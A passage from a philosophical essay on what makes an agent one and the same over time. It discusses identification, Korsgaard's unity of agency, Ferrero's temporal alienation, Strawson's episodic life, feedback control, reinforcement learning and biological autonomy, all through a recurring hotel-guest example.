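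But a second-order desire is only another desire. If the addict's wish to refrain speaks for him because he has endorsed it, we can ask whether he has endorsed the endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a first-order desire, and that this settles the matter at every higher level. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that calling a commitment decisive is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider any higher level. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt conceded his first account had been "terribly obscure".

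Frankfurt later compared the person to someone checking a sum, for whom stopping isn't arbitrary once they are confident that another check would give the same result. Later still, he held that being satisfied with a desire is enough, meaning that one has no interest in changing how one stands toward it. Peeters accepts that these answers stop the regress, but argues that they don't give sufficient grounds for being a person.

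They also don't connect one day with the next. Monday's guest may be fully satisfied with wanting the sea, and Tuesday's guest with wanting the city. Frankfurt was mainly worried about conflict within a person at one time. He wrote that if someone's second-order desires conflict so badly that the person can't side with any first-order desire, the condition "destroys him as a person". Levine suggests an example in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* of someone who wishes they were both more conservative and more radical. Such a person would be torn every time they read the news. But if they were wholeheartedly conservative on odd days and radical on even days, they would never feel torn.

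### Velleman's missing agent

J. David Velleman had a more general worry about explaining people by their mental states. On the standard account of action, a desire and a belief together cause a bodily movement. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman describes meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His replies to the friend's remarks grow sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had produced his replies. His desires and beliefs caused what he did, but he feels that the replies came from his resentment and that he himself took no part.

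Adding a second-order desire doesn't help, because a person can feel just as estranged from that desire. Velleman describes the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". To solve it, he looks for a mental state that plays the agent's role, and he proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its force to whichever motive the best reasons support. A person can't step back and assess this desire without relying on it, since assessing a motive means asking what reasons support it.

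In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby argues that this solution brings in "too little too late". It is too little because an agent is a whole human being, not a state inside someone's mind. It is too late because the human being was already involved. The resentful friend's desires were his, even if he disliked them, and we understand his failure of self-control only by comparing it with capacities he has as a person. Someone who puts on her coat, buys a newspaper and catches the bus home doesn't need a special state to make her an agent either. Hornsby says that if the standard account leaves the agent out, it does so everywhere, and we should reject it instead of adding to it.

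Hornsby seems right about what is missing from a list of mental states. But the human being she puts back is the same on Monday and Tuesday however the guest's values change, which we already knew. Velleman's proposal doesn't explain what unifies an agent over time either. Monday's guest, Tuesday's guest and the hotel clerk may all want to act in accordance with reasons, so that desire can't be what links the two guests and excludes the clerk.

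### Korsgaard on having one body

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument Parfit's view that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She argues that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent, because they have to act. She starts with the unity of an agent at a single moment.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that join the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. In certain experiments, each hemisphere then seems unaware of what the other is doing. One man with a divided brain tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. Korsgaard asks us to imagine that your two hemispheres disagree, and that each sends its own orders to your limbs. Neither would get anything done until they agreed. On her view, you are one agent at a given time because you have to act and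 have only one body to act with.

A further reason comes from the way people deliberate. When you are deciding whether to get up or stay in bed, you think of yourself as something over and above the two desires that chooses between them for a reason, and you don't just wait to see which desire is stronger. To choose in this way is to identify with some principle, such as "I keep my appointments", and the principle unifies you. Korsgaard doesn't claim that a separate thing in the mind does the choosing. People can regard an action either as an event to explain or as something to decide on and justify, and she thinks they must see themselves as its author when they take the second view. If she is right, Velleman was mistaken to search for the agent among the causes of the action.

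Korsgaard admits that her argument so far explains only how an agent is unified at a single moment. The body lasts, but by itself it "could still be a series of agents". She extends the argument by considering what people choose. A career, a friendship or a family takes years, and even taking a vitamin for one's health makes sense only if one expects to be around later. She concludes that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

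Korsgaard also objects to explaining a life as a bargain among selves. She says that asking why the present self should cooperate with later ones assumes that it already has reasons of its own that have nothing to do with them. But to choose anything, the present self has to identify with something, which may well extend into the future. For example, a woman who decides as a doctor in training already has reasons that concern the doctor she will be. Korsgaard concludes that we can give no clear content to the idea of a merely present self. This is a good objection to the assumption that every self starts out selfish, but it is weaker when the present self has concerns that extend years ahead and its successor will have different ones, as with the 20-year-old Russian nobleman.

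### How far the need to act extends

The argument from the body works because the two hemispheres need to use the same limbs at the same time, so nothing happens unless they agree. Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest use the body at different times, so Monday's guest can change the booking and Tuesday's guest can change it back. Their disagreement costs $100, but it doesn't stop either of them from acting. Sharing a body therefore requires agreement only for as long as an action lasts.

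How long that is depends on the action. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, distinguishes two kinds of extended activity. Some activities can go on for a long time without anyone keeping the whole in mind. A bacterium that always moves toward the nearest sugar will end up at the source, though no step is aimed at it. A driver may compare two highways to a city, pick one, and from then on just stay in lane and follow the traffic. Other activities require someone to keep track of the whole throughout. A mason building an arch has to place each stone with the finished arch in view, and stopping before the keystone is in leaves only a heap of stones. Similarly, a phrase near the end of a sonata has to answer one near the beginning.

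Ferrero thinks that many of the things people value most require someone to keep the whole in mind, and that this is a better reason to be able to decide in advance what one will do than the time and trouble that deciding in advance saves.

Someone who wants to carry out a project that takes time has a reason to be one agent for as long as it takes. This result is important, but it doesn't give them a reason to be one agent for a whole life. A guest might need to be one agent for a week in August to carry out one plan, and for three years to carry out another, with nothing to connect the two. Korsgaard would say that people see their projects as parts of a plan of life. Some do, but Millgram's professor had to give his plan up, and other people never have one. The reason also depends on still wanting the project, so it can't establish that Tuesday's guest ought to keep wanting the sea.

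A project can also belong to more than one human being. If a pianist fell ill halfway through a sonata and another finished it from the same place, the second would have to keep the whole piece in mind just as the first had. Korsgaard accepts this sort of consequence. She says there are "agents of different sizes" and compares a person to a state. In her terms, a nation is a group with a shared history and traditions, and it becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of settling conflicts and making decisions together. Similarly, the various activities in one human body become a person when they come under a common way of deciding. The human body is the basic unit only because of the technology we have. If people were copied into new matter once a year to keep them from ageing, as in an example of Thomas Nagel's, each series of copies could carry out long plans and would count as one person.

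The comparison with a state raises the question of whether an agent survives a change in how it decides. A country that replaces its constitution by following the old one's procedure seems to continue in a way that a conquered country doesn't. Korsgaard says something similar about people. When philosophers imagine a mad surgeon altering someone's memories or character overnight, readers tend to feel that the victim is gone. She suspects they feel this because someone else made the change. A coward who chooses to take a drug that gives him real courage becomes very different, but because he changed himself, he may still be the same person in the way that matters to him.

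This idea is attractive, and it explains why a gradual, chosen change of career feels so different from an injury. It is harder to apply to the hotel guest, whose liking for the sea disappeared overnight without anyone choosing the change. Korsgaard allows that a person can make a desire more fully their own by endorsing it after it arises, but if Tuesday's guest endorses the new liking for museums, only Tuesday's guest has done so. She leaves open what to say about people who change drastically after a tragedy. To count a change as self-made, we also have to treat the person who started it and the person who came out of it as one author. Otherwise, an earlier agent has only arranged for a later one to replace it, as a founder might train a successor.

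### Ferrero on the passage of time

In his 2022 chapter, Ferrero explains why this difficulty arises even for people with one body and long projects. He starts from the fact that a temporal self can act only in the present.

The same is true of thinking. You can remember last week's opinions and predict next week's, but you can adopt, revise or drop an opinion only in the present. It is also true of an evaluative standpoint, because a standpoint guides a person only through what they think and do. A woman may have decided ten years ago to put her children before her work for the rest of her life, but that priority guides her today only if she accepts it today. She can always become estranged from the standpoint she had then, but she can't be completely estranged from the one she has now, even if she is unsure about parts of it.

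Ferrero calls this temporal alienation, and says that the mere passage of time makes it possible, even without a conversion or a head injury. A decision made yesterday still needs someone to go along with it today, and that person can decline.

One might reply that she isn't entitled to decline yesterday's standpoint, because it was hers. Ferrero's answer to the reluctant self who reasons "because it is me" applies here too. He says that continuity allows her to change, and that integration assumes she already shares the standpoint. Continuity may produce some inertia, since it is often easier to carry on with something than to stop, but a habit of going on isn't a reason to go on. People can be integrated and still fail to live up to their commitments, but each of their temporal selves has to be committed to trying. A self that refuses isn't yet part of the whole that the reply appeals to.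 Ferrero does allow that past agreement can carry some weight. Having kept to a standpoint for ten years may be a consideration in favour of keeping to it for another, as long as one doesn't mistake it for proof that one already shares it.

The argument seems sound, but it may make rejection too easy. If you believed yesterday that the bank closes at four, you can't drop the belief this morning for no reason. Ferrero (2014) argues in *Diachronic Structural Rationality* that it is irrational to discard a remembered attitude arbitrarily, without suspecting that your memory is faulty or that you were wrong at the time. A mind that did this regularly would be confined to the present and could never learn anything. Ferrero had hoped to find a stronger requirement of this kind but did not. This one applies only to attitudes a person has retained, and he doesn't count forgetting as irrational. It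 would therefore be irrational for the guest to wake up still liking the sea and drop that liking on a whim, but not to wake up without it.

Ferrero also notes that even the simplest requirement of rationality applies only to someone who lasts for a little while, because correcting a mistake takes time. He treats this short persistence as a precondition for any requirement of rationality, so rationality can't produce it.

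Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, gives the earlier standpoint more authority. He proposes that you should reconsider an intention in light of new information only if it would have changed your assessment when you first deliberated. Suppose Ann has decided to spend the summer in South Korea, and then learns that a colleague thinks Sweden is nicer. If she would have dismissed this when she was deciding, she shouldn't reopen the question now. On this rule, the hotel guest, who learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday, should not have reconsidered, which is what most people would say. But the rule requires Ann to consult the standpoint from which she first decided because the decision was hers, and Altner assumes that the facts about what an agent ought to do belong to a single subject. Someone who doubts that Monday's deliberation was theirs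 will also doubt that they should defer to it.

### Becoming one by accepting an invitation

Since neither kind of identity can compel the later self to take up the earlier standpoint, Ferrero concludes that integrated identity and identification arise together, and that it is a mistake to look for an identity that comes first and justifies identification. When a person settles on something that will take time, they in effect invite their later selves to carry it on as the same agent. A later self that accepts takes the standpoint as its own, and so makes itself part of the agent who issued the invitation.

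An agent that unifies itself by identifying with its past and future is a little like two people who become spouses by agreeing to marry. Nobody thinks their agreement is circular, since they don't have to be spouses already to make it. The analogy is limited because the bride and groom both exist before the wedding, whereas Ferrero says that the later self doesn't exist separately before joining the larger agent. At each moment, whoever is thinking and acting either continues the larger agent or stands apart as a separate one.

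Ferrero acknowledges that this sounds too elaborate for ordinary life. People usually accept the identification without noticing. You don't wake up and consider whether to be the person who went to bed. Memory, habit and familiar surroundings maintain the standpoint, and people face the question only when something threatens it. Suppose a woman lives in a stable place, repeats the same tasks every day and never thinks further ahead than the evening. She might be integrated for only twenty-four hours at a time. If someone asks her to save for a retirement thirty years away, Ferrero thinks nothing forces her to identify with the old woman who will need the money, whom she could treat as another person.

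Identification also differs from the cooperation between selves that Ainslie and McClennen describe. Selves that identify with one another share a single standpoint, while cooperating selves keep their own standpoints and happen to agree. We need a special justification for making one person suffer so that another can benefit, but a person may accept a painful operation this year for better health next year. Because its selves share a standpoint, an integrated agent can make trades like this throughout its life, and it is responsible for all of its actions, not just the latest ones.

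For the hotel, the account gives these results:

| Does Tuesday's guest take up Monday's standpoint? | What Tuesday's guest does | How many integrated agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keeps the seaside room | One |
| Yes | Pays to change back anyway | One, who has failed to live up to a commitment |
| No | Pays to change back | Two, in one continuous human being |

The middle row is an advantage because it allows a single agent to be inconsistent over time. Unlike with the utility and bargaining accounts, we can also state the relation between the two days without first assuming that one agent made both choices, since the relation consists of an attitude that Tuesday's guest has or lacks.

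However, the relation can't be the attitude alone. A devoted student might take up a dead teacher's standpoint and think of the teacher's unfinished work as her own, but she would still be someone else. Ferrero sensibly excludes the student by also requiring continuity. The agent's unity then depends partly on the lasting human being, and we may wonder why continuity should matter so much if it gives a later self no reason to accept anything.

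The account also explains what unity consists of better than it explains why unity occurs. The usual explanation for why Tuesday's guest accepted the invitation is that the liking for the sea was still there in the morning. This is a fact about memory and habit, and it would be just as true of a series of selves who merely happened to agree. Nor can the one who accepted be the integrated agent, which doesn't yet include Tuesday. It has to be whoever was thinking at the time, and that is already an agent of some kind, with attitudes that belong together. Ferrero therefore takes these shorter agents for granted, but still explains how a longer one could arise from them.

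Slow change causes a different problem. Suppose that the Russian nobleman's politics drift from left to right over forty years. At 40 he still endorses some of what he believed at 20, and he expects to keep some of his present views at 60. He may therefore identify partly with the young man and partly with the old one, who have nothing in common with each other. His life is continuous throughout but not integrated throughout, because integration can join the man of 20 to the man of 40, and the man of 40 to the man of 60, without joining the man of 20 to the man of 60. The young man may also refuse to identify with the man of 40, even though the man of 40 identifies with him. Ferrero raises these cases without trying to settle them, but he warns that a standpoint general enough to cover the whole life might have hardly any content. Carol Rovane goes further and argues that the number of agents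 a human being amounts to can depend on the projects they take on.

### Strawson on living without a story

If identification is up to each self, someone might do without it. Galen Strawson thinks that many people do, and that he is one of them. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he distinguishes two temperaments. Diachronic people naturally think of the self they are now as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people know that they are human beings with a past, and can remember it, but they don't naturally think of the self they are now as having been there then, or as being there in the distant future.

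Strawson's example is his memory of falling out of a boat. He remembers the fall from the inside, with the water rushing up to meet him, but the memory gives him no sense that it happened to the self he is now. Velleman (2020) thinks a memory of that kind is exactly what connects the two selves. In the introduction to *Self to Self*, he holds that a person's past selves are the past people whose experiences he can remember as if through their eyes. He and Strawson differ about whether anything more than such a memory is needed for the man in the boat to be one's own past self. Strawson's report suggests that a person can remember an experience from the inside without identifying with the person who had it.

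He rejects both the claim that people normally experience their lives as a story and the claim that they ought to. People who keep telling their own story tend to revise it in their favour, he says, and so understand themselves less accurately. He also doesn't think an episodic life has to be shallow. Good friends need to care about each other now, but they don't have to dwell on what they did together years ago. The past can also shape someone who never thinks about it, just as years of practice shape a musician's playing even if the musician doesn't remember practising.

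Ferrero accepts that such a life is possible and that nothing about identity rules it out. But he disagrees that closer integration usually does more harm than good, since some worthwhile things may be available only to agents who are integrated over time. Promises are a good test of this disagreement. If Strawson promised last year to help a friend move house, the friend will expect him to come and to regard himself as bound. An episodic person can do this by accepting responsibility for what the same human being promised. But then he is treating a past commitment as binding on him now, which is a large part of what Ferrero means by identification, even if he doesn't feel that he was there when the promise was made. Strawson has a strong case against the view that everyone needs a story of their life, but it is weaker as evidence that people can live well as a series of separate agents,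 because an episodic person may identify with the past in practice more than in feeling.

### What observers count as the same person

Strawson relied largely on his own experience. In five experiments reported in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked many other people what makes someone the same person. In one, participants read about a man who had part of his brain replaced after an accident. In different versions he lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants were least willing to say that he was still the same man when he had lost his conscience. Other experiments asked about a pill that would alter a single trait, and about meeting a friend after forty years. Moral traits consistently mattered most. Memories mattered too, especially emotional and autobiographical ones,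 while changes in perception mattered about as little as changes in the body.

Imaginary transplants are a poor guide to how people react to someone they know, so for *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 people with a relative who had one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory first. Frontotemporal dementia often changes how people treat others, and can make a considerate person callous or dishonest. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly destroys the ability to move, so it provided a comparison. The relatives rated how much the patient's abilities and traits had changed, and answered questions such as whether the patient seemed like a stranger or still felt like the same person underneath.

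Relatives reported the most disruption of identity in frontotemporal dementia, less in Alzheimer's disease, and least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Across the diseases, change in moral traits most strongly predicted relatives' feeling that the patient was no longer the same person. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for the other changes, and very few other symptoms had any. The more a patient's identity seemed to have changed, the more the relationship had suffered.

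This result is striking, particularly for anyone who thinks memory holds a person together, but it has some limits as evidence. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband may have judged his behaviour more harshly. The direction of change also seems to matter. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more inclined to say a man had become someone else when he went from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. If values were what made someone the same person, a change for the better should have counted as much.

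It is also unclear what people mean when they say that someone isn't the same person. A daughter who says this about her father still visits him and not the man in the next room, and she grieves because he has changed. Velleman makes a similar point about identity crises. A man who says he no longer knows who he is has lost a coherent picture of himself, but no one, including him, doubts that he is the man he was last year. Velleman thinks philosophers often confuse the qualities that make up someone's sense of who they are with whatever makes them the same person over time. The relatives' answers are good evidence about which qualities people treat as central to someone they love.

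These findings may bear more closely on integration, because moral traits are a large part of an evaluative standpoint, and the relatives noticed when that standpoint was gone. But on Ferrero's account it matters whether the patient still takes up the earlier standpoint, and the survey asked the families, not the patients. A man with frontotemporal dementia might steal from a shop without embarrassment and still speak of his honest years as his own. His wife might see him as a stranger even though he noticed no break.

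## Can control explain what makes an agent one?

Control requires much less than identification, which requires someone who can consider an earlier standpoint and adopt or reject it. Here, a system has control when it guides its own behaviour toward some state, which even a thermostat does to some extent. If such guidance could make a system one agent, we could explain an agent's unity without starting from a smaller agent that adopts or rejects standpoints.

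### Guiding a movement

The simplest kind of control is a feedback loop. Suppose a heater's job is to keep a room at 20 degrees. It repeats four steps:

1. Reference value: the setting is 20 degrees.
2. Measurement: the thermometer reads 18.
3. Error: 20 − 18 = 2, so the room is 2 degrees too cold.
4. Correction: the heater switches on, and stays on until the error is zero.

The loop works whether an open window or a frosty night made the room cold.

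Frankfurt used a similar idea in *The Problem of Action* (1978), a paper about what distinguishes actions from things that merely happen to us. The standard account looks for the mental states that caused a movement. Frankfurt objected that this concerns only what came before the movement, and argued that what matters is whether the person guides it as it happens. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the brake, but they are still guiding the car because they would correct it if it started to drift. This guidance doesn't require reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table, which directly controls its own movements. If a boy tied strings to its legs and moved them in the same pattern, the spider wouldn't be doing anything.

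But some guided movements aren't actions. When the light fades, a mechanism in your eyes adjusts your pupils, and it would readjust them if the light came back. Frankfurt says that you don't guide this movement, because you can't be identified with the mechanism that does. This seems right, but it means we have to know which mechanisms an agent can be identified with before we can say what the agent controls.

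In the more recent *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) holds that nothing can be an agent without some degree of control. He distinguishes exercising control from possessing it. Roughly, a darts player exercises control to the degree that a throw matches what they intended, and possesses it to the degree that their throws would still match their intentions in different pubs, with different darts and after a bad night's sleep. The intention must also cause the behaviour in the right way. If a waiter plans to drop a tray as a signal, and the thought makes him so nervous that he drops it by accident, his behaviour matches his intention but he hasn't controlled it. Shepherd develops an account of the right kind of causation in *The Shape of Agency*.

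The hotel guest had excellent control by Shepherd's standard. On Monday they intended to switch to the seaside room and did, and on Tuesday they intended to switch back and did. We judge each success by that day's intention, so succeeding both times doesn't show whether the two intentions belonged to one agent.

### One heater or two?

Now suppose that the heater holds 20 degrees by day and 16 by night. The same reading leads to opposite corrections:

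| Time | Reference value | Reading | Error | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 20 | 18 | 2 degrees too cold | On |
| 2 a.m. | 16 | 18 | 2 degrees too warm | Off |

This may be one controller with a schedule, or it may be two controllers, one for 20 degrees and one for 16, with a timer that connects the boiler to each in turn. The temperature record could be identical in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which we have.

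We could open the casing. Two complete thermostats from different manufacturers would be good evidence of two controllers. But if we found one thermometer, one switch and two separate circuits for the settings, it would be unclear whether to count the thermometers or the circuits.

Behaviour that takes both settings into account would be a better clue that there is a single controller, but separate controllers can also be coordinated to produce it. Suppose the room is at exactly 16 degrees at 5 a.m., and the heater comes on so that the room will reach 20 by 6. The night setting alone gives an error of zero, so the early start must be preparation for the day setting. People prepare in a similar way when they go to bed early before an exam. But someone could have wired a separate night controller to start the heater an hour early, much as a baker on the night shift lights the ovens for the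 morning shift.

We can't tell how many controllers there are from their reference values, because two heaters in different houses may both be set to 20 degrees, and one heater may have several settings. Feedback explains why a room stays at 20 degrees once the heater is set to 20, but we need something else to explain why two settings belong to one system.

### Trading one goal off against another

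Shea makes one suggestion in *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 essay on what would make an AI system an agent. His main example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. To make progress on either goal, the person has to weigh them against each other in a fairly stable way. If he acts on one goal and soon undoes the result for the sake of the other, he may achieve neither. Shea concludes that agents need mechanisms for trading off their goals, and that more sophisticated mechanisms make a system more of an agent.

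The hotel guest did what Shea warns against. A heater set to 20 degrees and an air conditioner set to 16 would do something similar in the same room. Both would run all day, and the room would probably reach neither temperature. A central unit that controlled which had priority would stop the waste and give us some reason to call the arrangement one system.

This is a promising answer because we can look for such a mechanism without already knowing how many agents there are. The answer also allows one agent to be inconsistent. Shea says that substantial incoherence is normal in human beings, so the guest may have had a mechanism that weighed the sea against the museums but did it badly that week.

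However, separate agents can also share a mechanism of this kind. Two florists might own one delivery van and pay a dispatcher to balance their orders by a fixed rule. This would save petrol, but the florists would still be separate agents. The mechanism's priorities may also change. If the guest's brain gave more weight to the sea on Monday and to the museums on Tuesday, the same organ would be weighing the options from two different evaluative standpoints.

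Perhaps a higher controller sets the priorities. For example, a household energy manager might keep the family comfortable for less than £4 a day by setting the heater to 20 degrees by day, 16 by night and 10 when the family is away. The three settings now belong together because they all serve one target. Human action often seems to have this structure, as when the aim of getting a drink determines where the hand should go.

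But the £4 limit is a reference value too. If it rises to £8 in April, we can ask whether the same energy manager has changed its target or a new one has taken over. A higher controller might have set both limits, but it would need a target of its own. In the household, we can stop at the person who pays the bill. But if the hierarchy is inside a person, nobody further up chooses the top value, so the hierarchy doesn't explain it.

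### Long projects, one step at a time

A similar structure appears in reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards. A reward function sets how much each outcome counts for its own sake. The value of an action is the total future reward the agent predicts from taking it. When an outcome differs from the prediction, the agent corrects the prediction, so learning is itself a kind of feedback loop.

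The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada applied this theory to human agency in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). According to a conference abstract, *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), the view is that people consult stored values at each decision and that their intentions explain little. Another abstract, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, says that every decision is therefore about the next step, and that the steps add up to a long project because the rewards ahead stay the same.

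Suppose someone is building a wardrobe over three evenings. Each evening's work costs them 10 units, the finished wardrobe is worth 100, and an evening of television is worth 5. The value of going on, compared with giving up and watching television on the remaining evenings, is:

| Evening | Going on | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 − 30 = 70 | 15 |
| Second | 100 − 20 = 80 | 10 |
| Third | 100 − 10 = 90 | 5 |

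They work every evening and finish the wardrobe, although they decide about only one evening at a time. They don't need an intention to carry the first decision over to the third. But all three calculations use the same value of 100 for the wardrobe. If they lost interest before the second evening and the finished wardrobe was worth only 15, going on would be worth 15 − 20 = −5 and they would stop. The decisions form one project because the rewards are stable, and the theory of next steps assumes that stability.

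In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a set of slides for a talk, Sripada calls the reward function the agent's "North Star". Biology or a designer has to supply it in advance, and the agent can't learn a better one, because the reward function determines whether learning has succeeded. An agent that finds cheese rewarding and grapes not may choose grapes by mistake, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. A higher reward function could select among lower ones, but it would also have to be supplied in advance. The energy manager's budget raised the same difficulty. Sripada concludes that agents of this kind aren't truly responsible for what they do.

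Tastes can change even when the reward function is fixed. In Sripada's example, a boy who enjoys displays of athleticism and being with his father and friends becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. From then on, the team's results are rewarding in themselves. The hotel guest could likewise have become attached to museums while the basis for forming attachments stayed the same. This resembles Stigler and Becker's claim that basic tastes never change, but adds a mechanism that we might be able to find in the brain. However, the boy's sister could have the same basis for forming attachments, so sharing it doesn't make two choosers one agent.

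### Is there one scale of value in the brain?

The theory might explain unity in another way if all of a person's goals compete on a single scale. Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that they usually do. Brain scans show that certain regions, especially the ventral striatum and the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, respond more strongly as an option's expected value rises. This holds for food, money, attractive faces and much else, and activity in these regions helps predict people's choices. Models that add up an option's advantages on different dimensions, such as the cost, safety and style of a car, also predict choices and reaction times quite well. Sripada adds that a brain without a common scale would have to store a separate trade-off for every pair of goods, which would be far too complicated.

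Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have objected that some learning methods calculate no values for options. A player who has learned to choose rock, paper and scissors equally often has acquired tendencies to act, not estimates of what each move is worth. Sripada replies that rewards trained those tendencies, so the common scale was used during learning. That reply is reasonable, and it suggests one way an old standpoint can outlast the feelings behind it, since a person whose rewards have changed may keep acting from habits that the old rewards produced.

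The brain also has several systems for guiding action, and their outputs can be hard to compare when they conflict. One might predict a value of 12 for option A and 4 for option B, while another favors B without assigning values. Sripada proposes that the brain then compares how accurate, fast and effortful the systems have been, and follows the better one. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, higher stakes made people rely more on slow, careful planning, but only where planning improved their results, so the stakes alone don't explain the change.

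Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is a universal scale. They suggest that people compare options only on more specific values, which may depend on their goals or state at the time. The guest might have compared the rooms for restfulness on Monday and for interest on Tuesday. Without a common scale, combining such comparisons is like combining different people's votes, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Roughly, the theorem is that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One person could then have as much trouble being consistent as the household that voted on its sofa.

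Brain scans make it likely that people often compare very different goods on one scale. Sripada allows for exceptions, so the two sides may partly disagree about how common these are. If there is such a scale, it is a quantity in the brain that influences choices, unlike the utilities that decision theorists derive from preferences. We might then be able to compare Monday's liking for the sea with Tuesday's liking for the city, which two separate utility functions don't allow. But a shared scale wouldn't by itself make the two likings part of one agent, just as measuring the temperatures of two houses in degrees doesn't give them a single heater.

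### What memory has to carry

Reinforcement learning also puts pressure on Bratman's planning theory. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) objects to his view that people first form an intention, which ends their deliberation about what to do, and then work out the means. The abstract proposes instead that planning is the simulation of future decisions in a model of the world, and that people select ends and means together. Its evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects which options are likely to be available later. Suppose one button leads to a good set of options 70 per cent of the time, and another does so 30 per cent of the time. If the good set is worth 8 and the bad set 2, the buttons are worth:

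first button: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

second button: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8

Someone who plans in this way should switch buttons if the probabilities are reversed, and people's choices do respond to such changes. This is good evidence that they look ahead. It isn't evidence that they keep no intention once they have decided, because the experiments concern how people reach a decision rather than what they do with it a week later.

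*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* argues that these models can't explain how people resist putting things off. Suppose you have to make an awkward phone call before Friday. You could delay it each day, but the risk that something will prevent it keeps growing. People can often plan such a call for early in the week and then make it. The abstract rejects three explanations for this: that you didn't mind the call much, that the growing risk made delay the worse option, and that you had learned to treat a sequence of steps as a unit. It argues that the models use memory only to supply facts and past events for each new decision, whereas people also need to remember what they decided and stay committed to it.

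The explanation from risk works better in some cases than this suggests. Suppose making the call feels like a loss of 10 if you do it today and 4 if you do it later, and each day's delay adds an expected loss of 5. On Wednesday, waiting until Thursday would mean a total loss of 5 + 4 = 9, so you would wait. On Tuesday you can foresee this, so you know that putting the call off means making it on Thursday, for a total loss of 10 + 4 = 14. You therefore call on Tuesday, without relying on any earlier intention. But if each day's delay adds a loss of only 1, then even on Monday it seems better to wait until Thursday, for a total loss of 3 + 4 = 7. Some people would call on Monday anyway because they had decided to over the weekend, and the critics' explanation fits them better.

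*Beyond Deliberation* is an attempt to combine the two theories. It holds that intentions filter a person's options before the person values them. Someone committed to a job in one town may never consider a job elsewhere they would have liked very much, and a system that responds only to value couldn't exclude it. But an intention has to stay in memory until it's time to act, and memories change. The abstract describes someone who chose a career months ago and, without reconsidering or learning anything important, finds that it no longer motivates her. Her brain may have replayed disappointing experiences and lowered the value it attaches to the plan. She may also have forgotten details, so that a commitment to a particular job has become a commitment to a kind of career, which the job in the other town would also satisfy.

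If this is right, something like it may have happened to the hotel guest on Monday night. It would explain how a standpoint can drift without anyone deciding to change it, and it would make it less natural to think of one chooser replacing another. But gradual change can lead as far from the original standpoint as sudden change. The proposal describes how a commitment passes through one person's memory, and we still have to decide whether that person has the same standpoint at the end as at the beginning.

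### Norms that a living thing sets for itself

Biology suggests a different source for the top value. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complain that most definitions of an agent assume that a distinct individual already exists. If an observer has to draw the line between the agent and its surroundings, someone else has to draw a line around the observer, and so on without end. They adopt the philosopher Hans Jonas's answer that a living thing has an identity of its own, unlike an artefact such as a clock, which gets its identity from people.

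On their account, an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, must actively influence its exchanges with those surroundings, and must do so according to norms of its own. They apply the conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
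| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" in the kitten's row means the kitten isn't the agent of the warming, and the tremor is likewise not something the person does. The bacterium meets all three conditions because of how it stays alive. Its chemical reactions produce and repair the membrane that contains them, and they would stop if it ran out of food. So some circumstances are good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and the philosopher of biology Alvaro Moreno give an even simpler example, a cell that pumps ions across its membrane to keep its internal concentrations within safe limits. These cells have reference values that nobody chose.

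López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw a similar contrast. A user gives a thermostat its purpose, whereas the parts of an organism have functions because they help maintain the organisation that sustains them. But they think earlier theories were too loose, and criticise a 2015 book by Moreno and Matteo Mossio for treating agency as a basic feature that appears once matter is alive, and *Defining Agency* for coming too close to equating agency with stability, which flames and hurricanes also have. The second criticism seems a little harsh, since Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own norms. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "agency" for systems that anticipate possible futures and adjust how they interact with the environment accordingly. They use "autonomy" for a system's ability to keep rebuilding its own organisation, and "goal-directedness"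 for its tendency to stay viable.

They also argue that self-maintenance necessarily takes time, because an organism's parts wear out and get replaced at different speeds. This helps explain what connects the two days at the hotel. Monday's body produced many of the cells and molecules in Tuesday's body, but none of those in the hotel clerk's. We can establish this without knowing anyone's preferences, so the explanation isn't circular.

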